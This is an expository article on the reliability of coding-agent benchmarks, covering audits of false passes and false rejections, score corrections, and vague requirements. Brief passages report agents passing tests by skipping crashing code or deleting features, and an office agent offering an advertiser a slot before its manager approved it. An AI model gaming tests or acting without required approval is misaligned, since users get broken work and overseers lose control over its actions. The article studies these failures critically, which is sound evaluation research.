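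Yu and colleagues describe all 2,184 rejected patches, 19.8% of the total, as incorrect. Two of their checks give this some support. They inspected the added tests for all 500 tasks, found requirements specific to the reference patch in 53 of them, and rewrote or removed those requirements. They also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. But they sorted these patches by type of error and had no category for patches whose correctness cannot be determined from the issue. Wang and colleagues had put two thirds of their sample in that category.

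The SWE-ABS study opens with the task django-10973, which is to change how Django passes a database password to a PostgreSQL program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test uses only text passwords, and an added test with a numeric password rejects patches from 25 agents. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so whether these patches are wrong depends on whether Django should accept one. Some of the 2,184 are probably just as debatable.

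Others are plainly wrong, and Li and colleagues give an example from django-11276. Django's `escape` function turns certain characters into HTML codes, and its `urlize` function turns those codes back into characters before making web addresses into links. Resolving the issue required changing the format of the codes. The agent Trae changed `escape` but not `urlize`, so some links came out wrong. The original test checks only `escape`, so the patch passed.

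Li and colleagues took more precautions against tests that are specific to the reference patch. They rewrote the patch's code without changing its behaviour and kept only the new tests that it still passed. This left 1,014 new tests on 211 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With these tests added, the resolution rates of the top ten agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

UTBoost's tests lowered the agents' scores by an average of 0.7 points, while SWE-ABS's tests lowered them by 14.6 points for the same agents and patches. Such figures depend on how often the agents were wrong, how hard the researchers searched for errors, and how strictly they held agents to the reference patch.

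Newer models still have this problem. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, which resolved 85% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. About a quarter of its patches that passed every hidden test had a counterexample, an input on which the patch behaved incorrectly. Correctness was again judged against the reference patch, so this figure too may include differences that a user would accept.

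### Breaking the reference patch on purpose

All of these rates depend on which agents' patches the researchers collected. Another approach is to damage the reference patch and check whether any tests fail. Li and colleagues did this to find out where new tests were needed. They made small edits that changed the patch's behaviour, such as replacing `>` with `>=` or swapping `and` with `or`, and also had a language model suggest less mechanical ones. On 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least one damaged version passed all the original tests. This figure measures how much room the tests leave for mistakes, not the share of agents' patches that are wrong, since agents may rarely make those particular mistakes.

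Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, used a cruder kind of damage to audit DeepSWE, the benchmark of invented tasks with handwritten tests, whose graders they call the strongest official ones they examined. They excluded seven of the 113 tasks because the reference patch did not reliably score full marks in their set-up. For each of the other 106, they took the full reference patch, removed one hunk (a block of neighbouring edits) and scored the rest, repeating this for every hunk. On 36 tasks, at least one of these reduced patches still received full marks.

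Zhang and colleagues consider such a patch "incomplete by construction" and count all 36 tasks as showing a defect in the grader. This is right only if the task required every block. A block might contain only a comment, a cleanup of working code, or a safeguard that the task description didn't require. DeepSWE's reference patches are long enough that they could easily include an optional block, and a single one is enough to put a task among the 36.

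When they removed single lines instead of blocks, the reduced patch got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of these the removed line was a comment or documentation. They therefore report only the figure for blocks as a defect, but that figure is also open to doubt because a whole block can be documentation too.

On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues cut short the reference solution or corrupted its output, and the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 results. They then checked those 44 and found that 34 still met every requirement of the task, so only 10 were false acceptances.

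The Terminal-Bench proportion may not carry over to DeepSWE, because cutting a script short is different from deleting part of a patch. But it suggests that some of the 36 tasks have nothing wrong with their tests. Confirming this would require comparing each removed block with the task description. The audit could also miss bad tests, because it only tried patches with parts removed, not patches with other mistakes, such as a wrong condition in an otherwise complete patch.

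On SWE-bench Verified, whether the tests reject a damaged patch depends on the kind of damage. Zhang and colleagues removed one added line from the reference patch on most of the 140 tasks they tried. The official tests rejected the damaged patch every time, except on two tasks with unstable results. But when Li and colleagues altered patches in the same benchmark, they found versions that passed the tests on 77% of the tasks. Part of the difference arises because they tried many edits per task and needed only one to pass. The rest may be because removing a line tends to break the fix altogether, while a slightly wrong condition affects only a few inputs.

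### When the only test is a crash

Some software has hardly any expected outputs to compare results with. Google's Syzbot service runs the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, on automatically generated inputs and reports the crashes. Many reports include a small program that reproduces the crash, which a repair system can use as its test.

*Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (Shehada, Feng and colleagues, 2025) collects 143 of these bugs, all memory errors. To grade a patch, its system compiles the patched kernel, starts it on 26 virtual machines and runs the program that triggers the crash in a loop for ten minutes. The patch passes if nothing crashes.

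Shehada and colleagues use 26 machines because about a third of the bugs don't cause a crash every time, so a kernel that still has the bug can run for ten minutes on one machine without crashing. An earlier system, kGym, tested on a single machine and reported a pass rate of 5.38%. When Shehada and colleagues reran kGym's method with the stricter test, the pass rate was 1.4%. They attribute the drop to crashes that happened not to occur in the single-machine test.

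Even testing on 26 machines shows only that the crash has stopped. A patch could stop it by skipping the code that crashes, much as Kali passed tests by deleting features. Shehada and colleagues randomly chose 31 of GPT-4o's passing patches and compared them with the developers' fixes. They judged 10 plausibly correct, meaning the patch followed the same logic as the developers' fix. Another 7 were helpful, in that they changed the right functions but didn't properly deal with the cause. The remaining 14 (45%) were wrong.

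With only 31 patches, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The definition of "wrong" is also rough. It includes patches that stop the crash but have little or nothing in common with the kernel developers' fix, so an unusual but valid repair could be counted as wrong. Still, CrashFixer's developers reported a similar 52% for patches from their own kernel-repair system. Both figures are far above the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated for SWE-bench Verified, as expected from a test that checks so little. With the same basic method, GPT-4o passed on 22% of the kernel bugs and GPT-5 Thinking later passed on 43%, but only GPT-4o's patches were checked by hand.

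## How often do tests reject work that is right?

OpenAI uses pylint-4551, a task in SWE-bench Verified, as an example of tests that reject correct work. The task came from an issue about Pyreverse, a tool that comes with the Python code checker Pylint and draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user complained that Pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. For an argument declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer who made the original change put part of it in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. If an agent reads the hints correctly but calls its function something else, Python stops at the import, and every test in the file counts as failed.

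A second example, sympy-18199, concerns a SymPy function that finds numbers x for which x^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it missed x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, such as when a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues, and also extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The task description covers only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two issues.

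OpenAI called the Pylint tests "narrow" because only one way of writing the fix passes them, and the SymPy tests "wide" because they check behaviour that nobody requested. A SymPy maintainer could fairly say that a patch for the missing zero leaves work to be done, but the patch does everything the agent was told to do.

### Screening by hand

The screening that produced SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove tasks whose tests reject valid solutions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers rated 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and, separately, on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 counted as severe.

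In one of the rejected tasks, scikit-learn-14520, a user points out that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The test requires the function to warn that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the developers had settled on while discussing the fix. An agent would have to guess both that the developers wanted a warning and how they had worded it.

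For each task, OpenAI kept only the most severe of the three developers' ratings. By this rule, 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% had issue descriptions that were too vague. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks for one of these faults or another serious one. It deliberately chose a rule that raises all three shares, accepting the loss of some sound tasks to be more confident about the tasks it kept. If each developer had wrongly flagged one sound task in ten, independently of the others, OpenAI would have lost 27% of the sound tasks.

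GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, partly because Verified has a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which should happen if faulty tasks had been lowering them.

### What the 59.4% describes

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models caused the remaining failures. It ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and too wide in 18.8%, and another 5.1% had other problems.

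The 59.4% applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the engineers reviewed. OpenAI chose those tasks because a model kept failing them, and faulty tests can cause such failures. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the engineers did not review the other 362.

The share of faulty tasks in such a sample also depends on how good the agent is. If 80 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have tests that reject every correct patch, an agent that solves half of the other 420 fails 290 tasks in all, and 28% of those are faulty. On the same benchmark, an agent that solves 95% of the other 420 fails only 101, and 79% of those are faulty.

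Eight months earlier, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had also started from failures, checking 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions at the time could solve. They judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. They were deliberately strict, and counted one task as invalid because its issue mentions only negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes. They then estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid.

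That is well below 16.4%, partly because they assumed that any task that most of the five submissions solved was sound. But an agent can pass an unfair test by guessing the required name or remembering it from training.

### SWE-bench Pro

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, argued that nobody should switch to it. The post reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude, and complained mostly about tests that checked too little. But one task, from the project Flipt, could only be passed with incorrect code. Flipt's "is not one of" operator mistakenly did the same thing as "is one of". The developers later fixed it, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix. The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test expects false.

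A commenter on the post had audited the whole public set and considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. They had reported this on the benchmark's code repository and received no reply.

In May 2026 Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's graders as part of the launch of DeepSWE, its rival benchmark. According to the news site VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, for 900 trials per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved its task. In one case, the original developer had moved some code into a private helper function, while the agent had written the same logic in place. The agent's patch failed because the test tried to import the helper.

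VentureBeat reports that SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time, rejected correct ones 24% of the time, and were wrong on about 32% of trials overall. The first two figures seem to be shares of all trials, because they add up to 32.5%. If instead 8.5% of the wrong patches had passed and 24% of the correct ones had failed, the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%.

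On that reading, the graders rejected a larger share of correct patches than the wording suggests. Suppose half of the trials passed. Then 41.5% of all trials were correct and passed, and another 24% were correct but failed, so 65.5% were correct. The graders would have rejected 37% of correct patches (24/65.5) and accepted 25% of incorrect ones (8.5/34.5).

Apart from Datacurve's interest in the outcome, there are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, the 900 trials cover only 30 tasks, and a single unfair test can reject up to 30 correct patches. As few as eight bad tasks could account for the entire 24%, and another sample of 30 tasks might easily contain four or twelve. Second, the verdicts came from a language model. They differed from the results of DeepSWE's graders on just 1.4% of trials (0.3% wrong patches accepted and 1.1% right ones rejected), so they were probably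 not random. But this doesn't show that the verdicts were right about SWE-bench Pro, where the tests and the task descriptions come from different people.

Lu and colleagues provide a rough outside check. They needed reliable tests for their own benchmark, so they had a language model score each task's official tests from 0 to 100, deducting points if the tests were too weak or checked how the fix was written. The tests reached the required 80 points on 461 of 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro and 110 of 113 in DeepSWE.

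### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, was published in July 2026 and covered all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents ran the tests and searched each codebase for conventions that might settle an apparent ambiguity, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

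OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one such task, from the Open Library project, in which the instructions call for a single space but the hidden test requires two.

Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole public benchmark. But "broken" also includes tasks whose tests are too weak to reject wrong patches. Weak tests were the main problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the main problem in the agents' review for 4.1%. Subtracting these leaves about 25% and 23% of tasks that are unfair to the agent, so the two reviews agree more closely on that share than on the total.

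A model can still pass a broken task, either because the tests are weak or because it supplies a detail that the instructions left out. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3% by then. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

OpenAI makes some of the models that the benchmark grades, so it has a stake in the answer, and it would help if others could check its decision on each task. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) complains that OpenAI published its finding without the label for each task, so nobody can recompute the scores on only the tasks OpenAI considers sound.

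### Scale AI's repair

Scale AI responded in October with a revised benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. They sorted the tasks by main defect.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
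| Fault in the grading scripts or the container | 228 | 19 |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Scale AI changed or removed 66% of the tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI had called broken. The third row accounts for most of the difference, and many of those repairs only stopped the grader from running tests that didn't count towards the verdict. But some of the faults were serious. In 16 of the discarded tasks, the list of required tests named an entire file, so an unrelated failure anywhere in that file would make the grader reject a correct patch.

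The first two rows are closest to OpenAI's narrow and wide tests. Together they cover 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark, a little below the 23% to 25% in OpenAI's two reviews.

In one task from the first row, agents had to report the name of a Mac application. The instructions gave the folder's name as the fallback, so two agent set-ups reported `Sample.app`. The test checked for `Sample`, because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending. Dan and colleagues fixed the task by adding the rule about removing the ending to the instructions. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on incidental details of the reference patch, because explaining those requirements would have given away the solution.

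To check the repairs that came out of the engineers' review, they gave the new instructions to a second engineer who had seen neither the old task nor the reference patch. They kept a repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. A passing solution is better evidence that the instructions are complete than another reader's opinion, but it shows only that one reasonable solution passes.

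On the revised benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, so the tests wrongly rejected at most 0.6% of its patches. Its score is slightly inflated because Dan and colleagues found some of the defects by looking at tasks that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, and nobody looked as closely at the tasks that only other models failed.

### From unfair tasks to rejected patches

All of these audits count tasks, except Datacurve's. An unfair test may reject every correct patch or only an unusual one, so we can't use the number of tasks with unfair tests to work out how many correct patches fail.

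*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) tried to measure how often tests reject correct work on the older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who know the codebase and the instructions but not the tests, and to decide whether every correct fix they might write would pass. A task counted as unfair only if both models decided that some correct fixes could fail. The two models flagged 100 of 112 tasks that earlier human reviewers had found unfair, and 4 of 94 that people and agents had both found unproblematic. They flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in the original SWE-bench Pro.

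One flagged task is django-16667, in which a date field crashes if someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the fixed code to return the text "0-0-0". The issue doesn't say what to return, and a fix that returns what the user typed, as Django already does for other invalid dates, would fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the unfair tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, all from the top 30 submissions. Of these, 61% passed the loosened tests. If those passes counted, each submission would have solved 33 to 60 more tasks, raising its score by about 7 to 12 percentage points.

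The 61% is probably too high, because a loosened test may also let wrong patches through. Aggarwal and Hu checked for this by having Claude loosen the tests on tasks that neither model had flagged. 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed, though some of them may have been right.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a stricter standard of proof to 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training agents. Two language models looked for unfair requirements, but a task counted as unfair only if an agent wrote an alternative fix that the official tests rejected. This happened on 1,091 tasks (48%). Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative, but models still had to judge whether the alternative was right. Of 588 attempts to add the missing requirement to a task without revealing the solution, only 184 passed a second audit.

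### What the errors do to a score

Suppose an agent's patches are right on a share p of the tasks. The grader rejects a share r of the right patches and accepts a share a of the wrong ones. The right patches that pass make up p(1 − r) of all tasks, and the wrong patches that pass make up (1 − p)a. The agent's score is therefore

observed = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − r − a).

If tests reject 25% of right solutions (r = 0.25) and accept 10% of wrong ones (a = 0.10), an agent that is right on 60% of the tasks scores 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 49%. An agent that is right on 80% scores 62%.

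| Truly right | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 40% | 36% |
| 60% | 49% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 100% | 75% |

If tests reject a share r of correct work and accept a share a of incorrect work, the measured difference between two agents is the true difference multiplied by 1 − r − a. With r = 25% and a = 10%, the multiplier is 0.65, so a 20-point lead shrinks to 13 points. A perfect agent scores only 75%, so agents close to perfect can appear to have stopped improving. The score is accurate only when an agent's true success rate is a/(a + r), about 29% here. It is too high for weaker agents and too low for stronger ones.

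When tests both reject right patches and accept wrong ones, the errors can nearly cancel in the average score but still shrink the differences between submissions. The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed 73.6% of the tasks on average before SWE-ABS added stronger tests, which rejected patches on 14.6% of all tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would add back about 8.9%. If the two sets of submissions are similar enough to combine, the true average is about 68%, close to the reported one. But the original tests would then reject about 13% of right patches and accept about 45% of wrong ones, so a real lead of ten points would show up as only about four. This calculation is rough because both studies probably overcount errors and they define a right patch differently. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests that the share of wrong patches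 accepted would be even higher if project maintainers set the standard, since it found that they would refuse roughly half of the passing patches.

### When the correction fails

None of the audits measures r precisely enough to recover the true rate reliably from the score. The formula for the true rate is p = (observed − a)/(1 − r − a). For a score of 62%, it gives 74% if r is 0.20, 80% if r is 0.25, and 87% if r is 0.30.

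The rates r and a must also be shares of the right patches and the wrong patches, respectively. Datacurve's figures are apparently shares of all trials, so 0.24 and 0.085 should not be used as r and a. To correct the score for the trials in its audit, one would add 24 percentage points and subtract 8.5, but this adjustment holds only for the agents and tasks in that sample.

A worse problem is that r and a may differ between agents. Suppose agent A is right on 60% of the tasks and agent B on 55%, but B is better at guessing the function names the developers chose, or has seen them in training. The grader rejects 25% of A's right patches and only 5% of B's, and accepts 10% of the wrong patches from both. A then scores 49% and B scores 57%, so the worse agent gets the higher score. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens B's lead, because A returns to 60% but B rises to 72%.

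Error rates measured on one group of agents may not apply to a later group either. With r = 0.25 and a = 0.10, the best model's 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro would correspond to a true rate of 108%, which is impossible, so those error rates can't be right for that model.

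## What counts as correct when the request is vague?

When a hidden test in SWE-bench Pro checked for something that the instructions left out, Scale AI usually added the missing requirement to the instructions. This makes the grading fairer, but it also does part of the agent's job. A developer who gets the request "round prices to the nearest cent" has to notice that ties need a rule, look for one in the codebase and, if there isn't one, ask the accountant. If the instructions specify "round half to even", the developer only has to write the function.

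Scale AI could instead leave such a request vague, as it would be in practice, but then a test that accepts only one way of rounding ties would fail an agent that reasonably chose another. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) points out that most coding benchmarks assume a single intended reading of each requirement. This keeps scoring simple, but readers can learn little from the scores about how models handle ambiguity.

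### How much real requests leave out

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark tasks with real requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. They took the first request in each session and removed those that did not ask for a change to the software or that contained pasted model output, which left 718.

GPT-5.4 then categorised the contents of these requests and of 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The categories for bug reports were the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the user's environment, and extras such as links and dates. The categories for feature requests were the feature, the motivation for it, and extras.

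Of the real requests, 88% contained only the problem or feature, sometimes with extras, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. The 88% figure covers only opening messages, though. Someone who types "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" can still answer a question or complain about the result, so the whole conversation may contain much more information.

Kim and colleagues built 381 task families to measure the effect of the missing information. Each family is one benchmark task with several versions of the request and a single reference patch. GPT-5.4 split the original problem statement into sentences, assigned each sentence to a category, and rewrote the text in the casual style of real users without changing code or error messages. Only 403 of the 1,229 problems contained every category, and a check by another model removed 22 of these, leaving the 381 families.

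In the main experiment, some tasks came with a request that described only the problem or feature, and others with a request that included extra information. The mix roughly matched the proportions found in SWE-chat. All seven models solved fewer tasks than they did with the original descriptions, by an average of 6.4 percentage points (9.1 for bug fixes and 3.7 for features). MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but led the third-place model by only half a point.

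Kim and colleagues then removed one kind of information at a time, using four of the models.

| Change to the request | Average change in resolution rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Bug fix: casual wording, same information | 0.0 |
| Bug fix: remove extras, environment and reproduction steps | −1.8 |
| Bug fix: then remove the desired behaviour | −8.0 |
| Feature: casual wording, same information | −1.8 |
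| Feature: remove the motivation, leaving only the feature | −3.4 |

The desired behaviour was the only item whose removal clearly lowered all four models' scores. More than half of the drop from removing the motivation came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points.

These numbers may not hold for the best agents, since the strongest model in the study solved only 53.9% of the tasks even with the original descriptions. The 381 tasks come from the third of the benchmark problems with the fullest descriptions. They were no easier than the rest, but reducing their descriptions to the bare problem probably removes more information than it would from a typical issue.

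### A worse agent or an unfair grader?

Kim and colleagues conclude that ordinary leaderboard scores overstate how well agents handle realistic requests. But they shortened the requests without changing what counted as a solution, so some of the 6.4-point drop may come from the grader rejecting reasonable interpretations of the shorter requests.

Sometimes the shorter request is still enough to determine the correct behaviour. The title of Grosse's report to Django, "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames", makes it obvious that the validator should reject such names, so an agent that gets this wrong has made a mistake. "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" leaves open whether the server should return an empty result or a clear error message. If nothing in the codebase favours either, the agent has to guess, and picking the wrong one is just bad luck.

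The results are consistent with both explanations. An agent can often work out the environment and the reproduction steps by running the program, so it makes sense that removing them lowers the score only slightly. The hidden tests check the desired behaviour, which an agent can only sometimes infer. To determine how much of the 8-point drop is due to the agent and how much to the grader, someone would have to read the patches that failed only after the desired behaviour was removed and decide, for each one, whether the agent could have inferred that behaviour from the codebase.

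A benchmark can require evidence in advance that an agent could have known what was expected. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which simulates office work rather than programming, counts a failed check against an agent only if it could have known. Each check must cite the place in the simulated workplace where the agent could have learned what was expected. For a coding task, the citation could be a line in the codebase that shows how the server treats other invalid input.

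### Whose reading counts?

A vague request is compatible with several specifications. Under one standard, a patch is correct only if it meets the specification the user had in mind. SWE-bench uses this standard, with the developers' tests representing what the user wanted. The advantage of this standard is that it matches what the user needs.

But this standard also rewards luck. Suppose a request leaves five details open, the codebase settles none of them, and an agent guesses each one correctly 80% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the agent gets all five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), however well it programs. The author may also have had no intention for the agent to discover, as with a shopkeeper who has never thought about ties.

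A more lenient standard accepts a patch that meets at least one of the reasonable specifications S₁ to Sₖ. This is harder to test than it looks, because the grader has to check that all the answers fit the same specification. Suppose the grader accepts either 0.12 or 0.13 for 0.125, and either 0.62 or 0.63 for 0.625. A program that returns 0.13 and 0.62 would pass, even though it rounds up in the first case and to even in the second, and so follows neither rule.

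Someone also has to decide which readings are reasonable. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, bases this on what models do, calling a requirement ambiguous if the task description doesn't state it and most models that have passed the task skip it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE have at least one ambiguous requirement, even though people wrote and reviewed the descriptions specifically for the benchmark.

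One of these tasks concerns log displays in Textual, a Python library for building text-based interfaces. The display should stay where it is when the user scrolls away from the newest entries, and a flag called `is_following_end` should record whether the display is following them. Every model whose patch had passed DeepSWE's official tests failed a test written for the audit. That test fails before the log contains any entries, so the disagreement is only about what the flag means for an empty log. The official tests evidently don't require a particular value in that case.

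The rule is practical, but it can misclassify a weakness the models share as ambiguity in the request. If most models failed to handle missing data, TestJack would not penalize any of them, even where any experienced developer would have handled it.

Under a third standard, the correct response to some requests is to ask a question. Let q be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, L the time lost if the guess is wrong, and c the time taken by asking. Asking is worthwhile if c < (1 − q)L. Suppose using the wrong rounding rule leads to an hour of rework, and answering a question takes the accountant a minute. If the agent has no idea which of two rules the shop uses, q is 0.5 and guessing loses 30 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the codebase already rounds half up in forty places, q might be 0.99. Guessing then loses only 36 seconds on average, so the agent should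 guess.

Some wrong guesses do much more harm than others. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which has agents build whole projects from scratch, notes that a missing requirement can affect the architecture and the interfaces that other programs use. An agent can reduce the harm of a wrong guess by stating it. If it tells an accountant "I rounded ties to even," the accountant can object immediately rather than find the error in the year-end accounts.

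Some choices aren't the agent's to make, even when its guess is good. Barres and colleagues describe an office task in which an agent offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. An agent may also need approval to choose the rounding rule in a company's tax accounts.

### Letting the agent ask

Researchers usually study clarifying questions by hiding part of a clear task, so they know what the agent needs to find out. *ClarEval* (2026) does this in three ways to each of 750 short programming problems, which gives 2,250 vague ones. One way is to delete the goal and leave only the background. An agent can hardly guess a missing goal, so these problems test whether it notices it has to ask.

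*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested each agent on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the full issue, with only a summary of it, and with the summary plus a chance to question a language model that played the user and had the full issue. For example, if an agent solved 60% of the tasks with the full issue, 40% with the summary and 50% when it could ask questions, asking would have recovered half of the 20-point drop.

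The simulated user also knew which files needed changing and could say so if asked. An agent might therefore improve because it was told which files to change, which a real user who had only run into a bug could not tell it. The models asked questions only when the prompt explicitly told them to.

If hidden tests alone determine the score, asking the user a question raises the score only if it leads to a better patch. An agent that guesses correctly by luck scores as well as one that asks a good question, and pointless questions don't lower the score. An agent that makes the wrong choice and clearly tells the user what it chose gets the same zero as one that hides the choice, although the first agent's user could correct the mistake in one message.

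*SWE-Clar* (2026) scores clarification separately from the finished program. Before building a new program, the agent reads the client's materials and questions a simulated client that has the complete requirements. It can also state how it interprets a requirement, for the client to confirm or correct. The agent then answers questions about the requirements, which gives a clarification score, and writes the program, which is graded by acceptance tests. The two scores make it possible to distinguish an agent that misunderstood the client from one that understood but wrote bad code. But because the agent is instructed to clarify critical details, the clarification score doesn't measure whether it would have known to ask without that instruction.

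The simulated client can also distort the agent's score by revealing too much or giving a wrong answer. Barres and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the simulator alone could shift agents' scores. In SWE-Clar, another model therefore checks each of the client's replies for accuracy and scope before the agent sees it.

### Requirements scattered across a company

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei et al., 2026) gives an agent a short request, but the agent can find the full requirements if it looks for them. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real codebases. For each one, the agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. The agent has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, resolve contradictions and write the code, which hidden tests then grade.

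*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the opening brief averages a little over 200 words and that the key requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues. GPT-5.6 Terra plays the colleagues, and the agent has eight hours. *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны* (Antipov, 2026) adds that some documents describe plans the company rejected long ago, and that colleagues may send the agent to someone else or put off answering.

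The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only 8 and 7 of the 101 assignments. An assignment is complete only if the agent meets every requirement and breaks nothing that already worked. An agent that passes 49 of an assignment's 50 new tests therefore scores 98% on tests passed for that assignment but hasn't completed it.

Failures on individual requirements add up quickly. In its final reports, Opus 5.5 listed 826 requirements as done, or about eight per assignment, and 31% of them failed their tests. If each of eight requirements had an independent 69% chance of being right, all eight would be right in roughly 5% of assignments (0.69⁸), which is close to the 7% that Opus completed.

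Missing information explains only part of the gap. Lei and colleagues gave Astra and a weaker model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. Both passed about 16 percentage points more of the fail-to-pass tests, but neither completed more assignments. Astra completed eight and Seed Evolving one, too few to rule out a small improvement. But the reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines on average, so a typical attempt probably had several unrelated faults, and better information fixed only some of them. Cornelißen reports that Opus already had the relevant requirement in 56% of the failed tests that could be traced to one.

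Unfair tests could produce the same pattern. A single test for a detail missing even from the "complete" requirements makes an assignment almost impossible to complete but barely changes the share of tests passed. Scale AI found many such tests in SWE-bench Pro, and assignments this large have more details that the requirements could omit.

How well the agents asked questions is easier to judge, because their colleagues had the missing information. Opus sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent an average of zero messages and learned about 2% of what its colleagues knew.

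## Would the people who maintain the software accept work that passes the tests?

The maintainers of a public software project decide which pull requests to merge, and they are usually the people who know its unwritten requirements. A maintainer reviewing a patch can object that it rounds ties the wrong way, breaks something no test covers, or will be hard to understand later. So one way to check a benchmark's results is to show maintainers the patches that passed its tests.

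The research organisation METR tested this in March 2026 with four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to be an additional sample of patches that had failed.

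### A blind review

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed the patch much as they would any pull request, and either accepted it or requested changes. They also rated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not who had written each one.

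Some of METR's choices favoured the agents. It deleted the debugging files the agents had left behind, and told the maintainers not to object to missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

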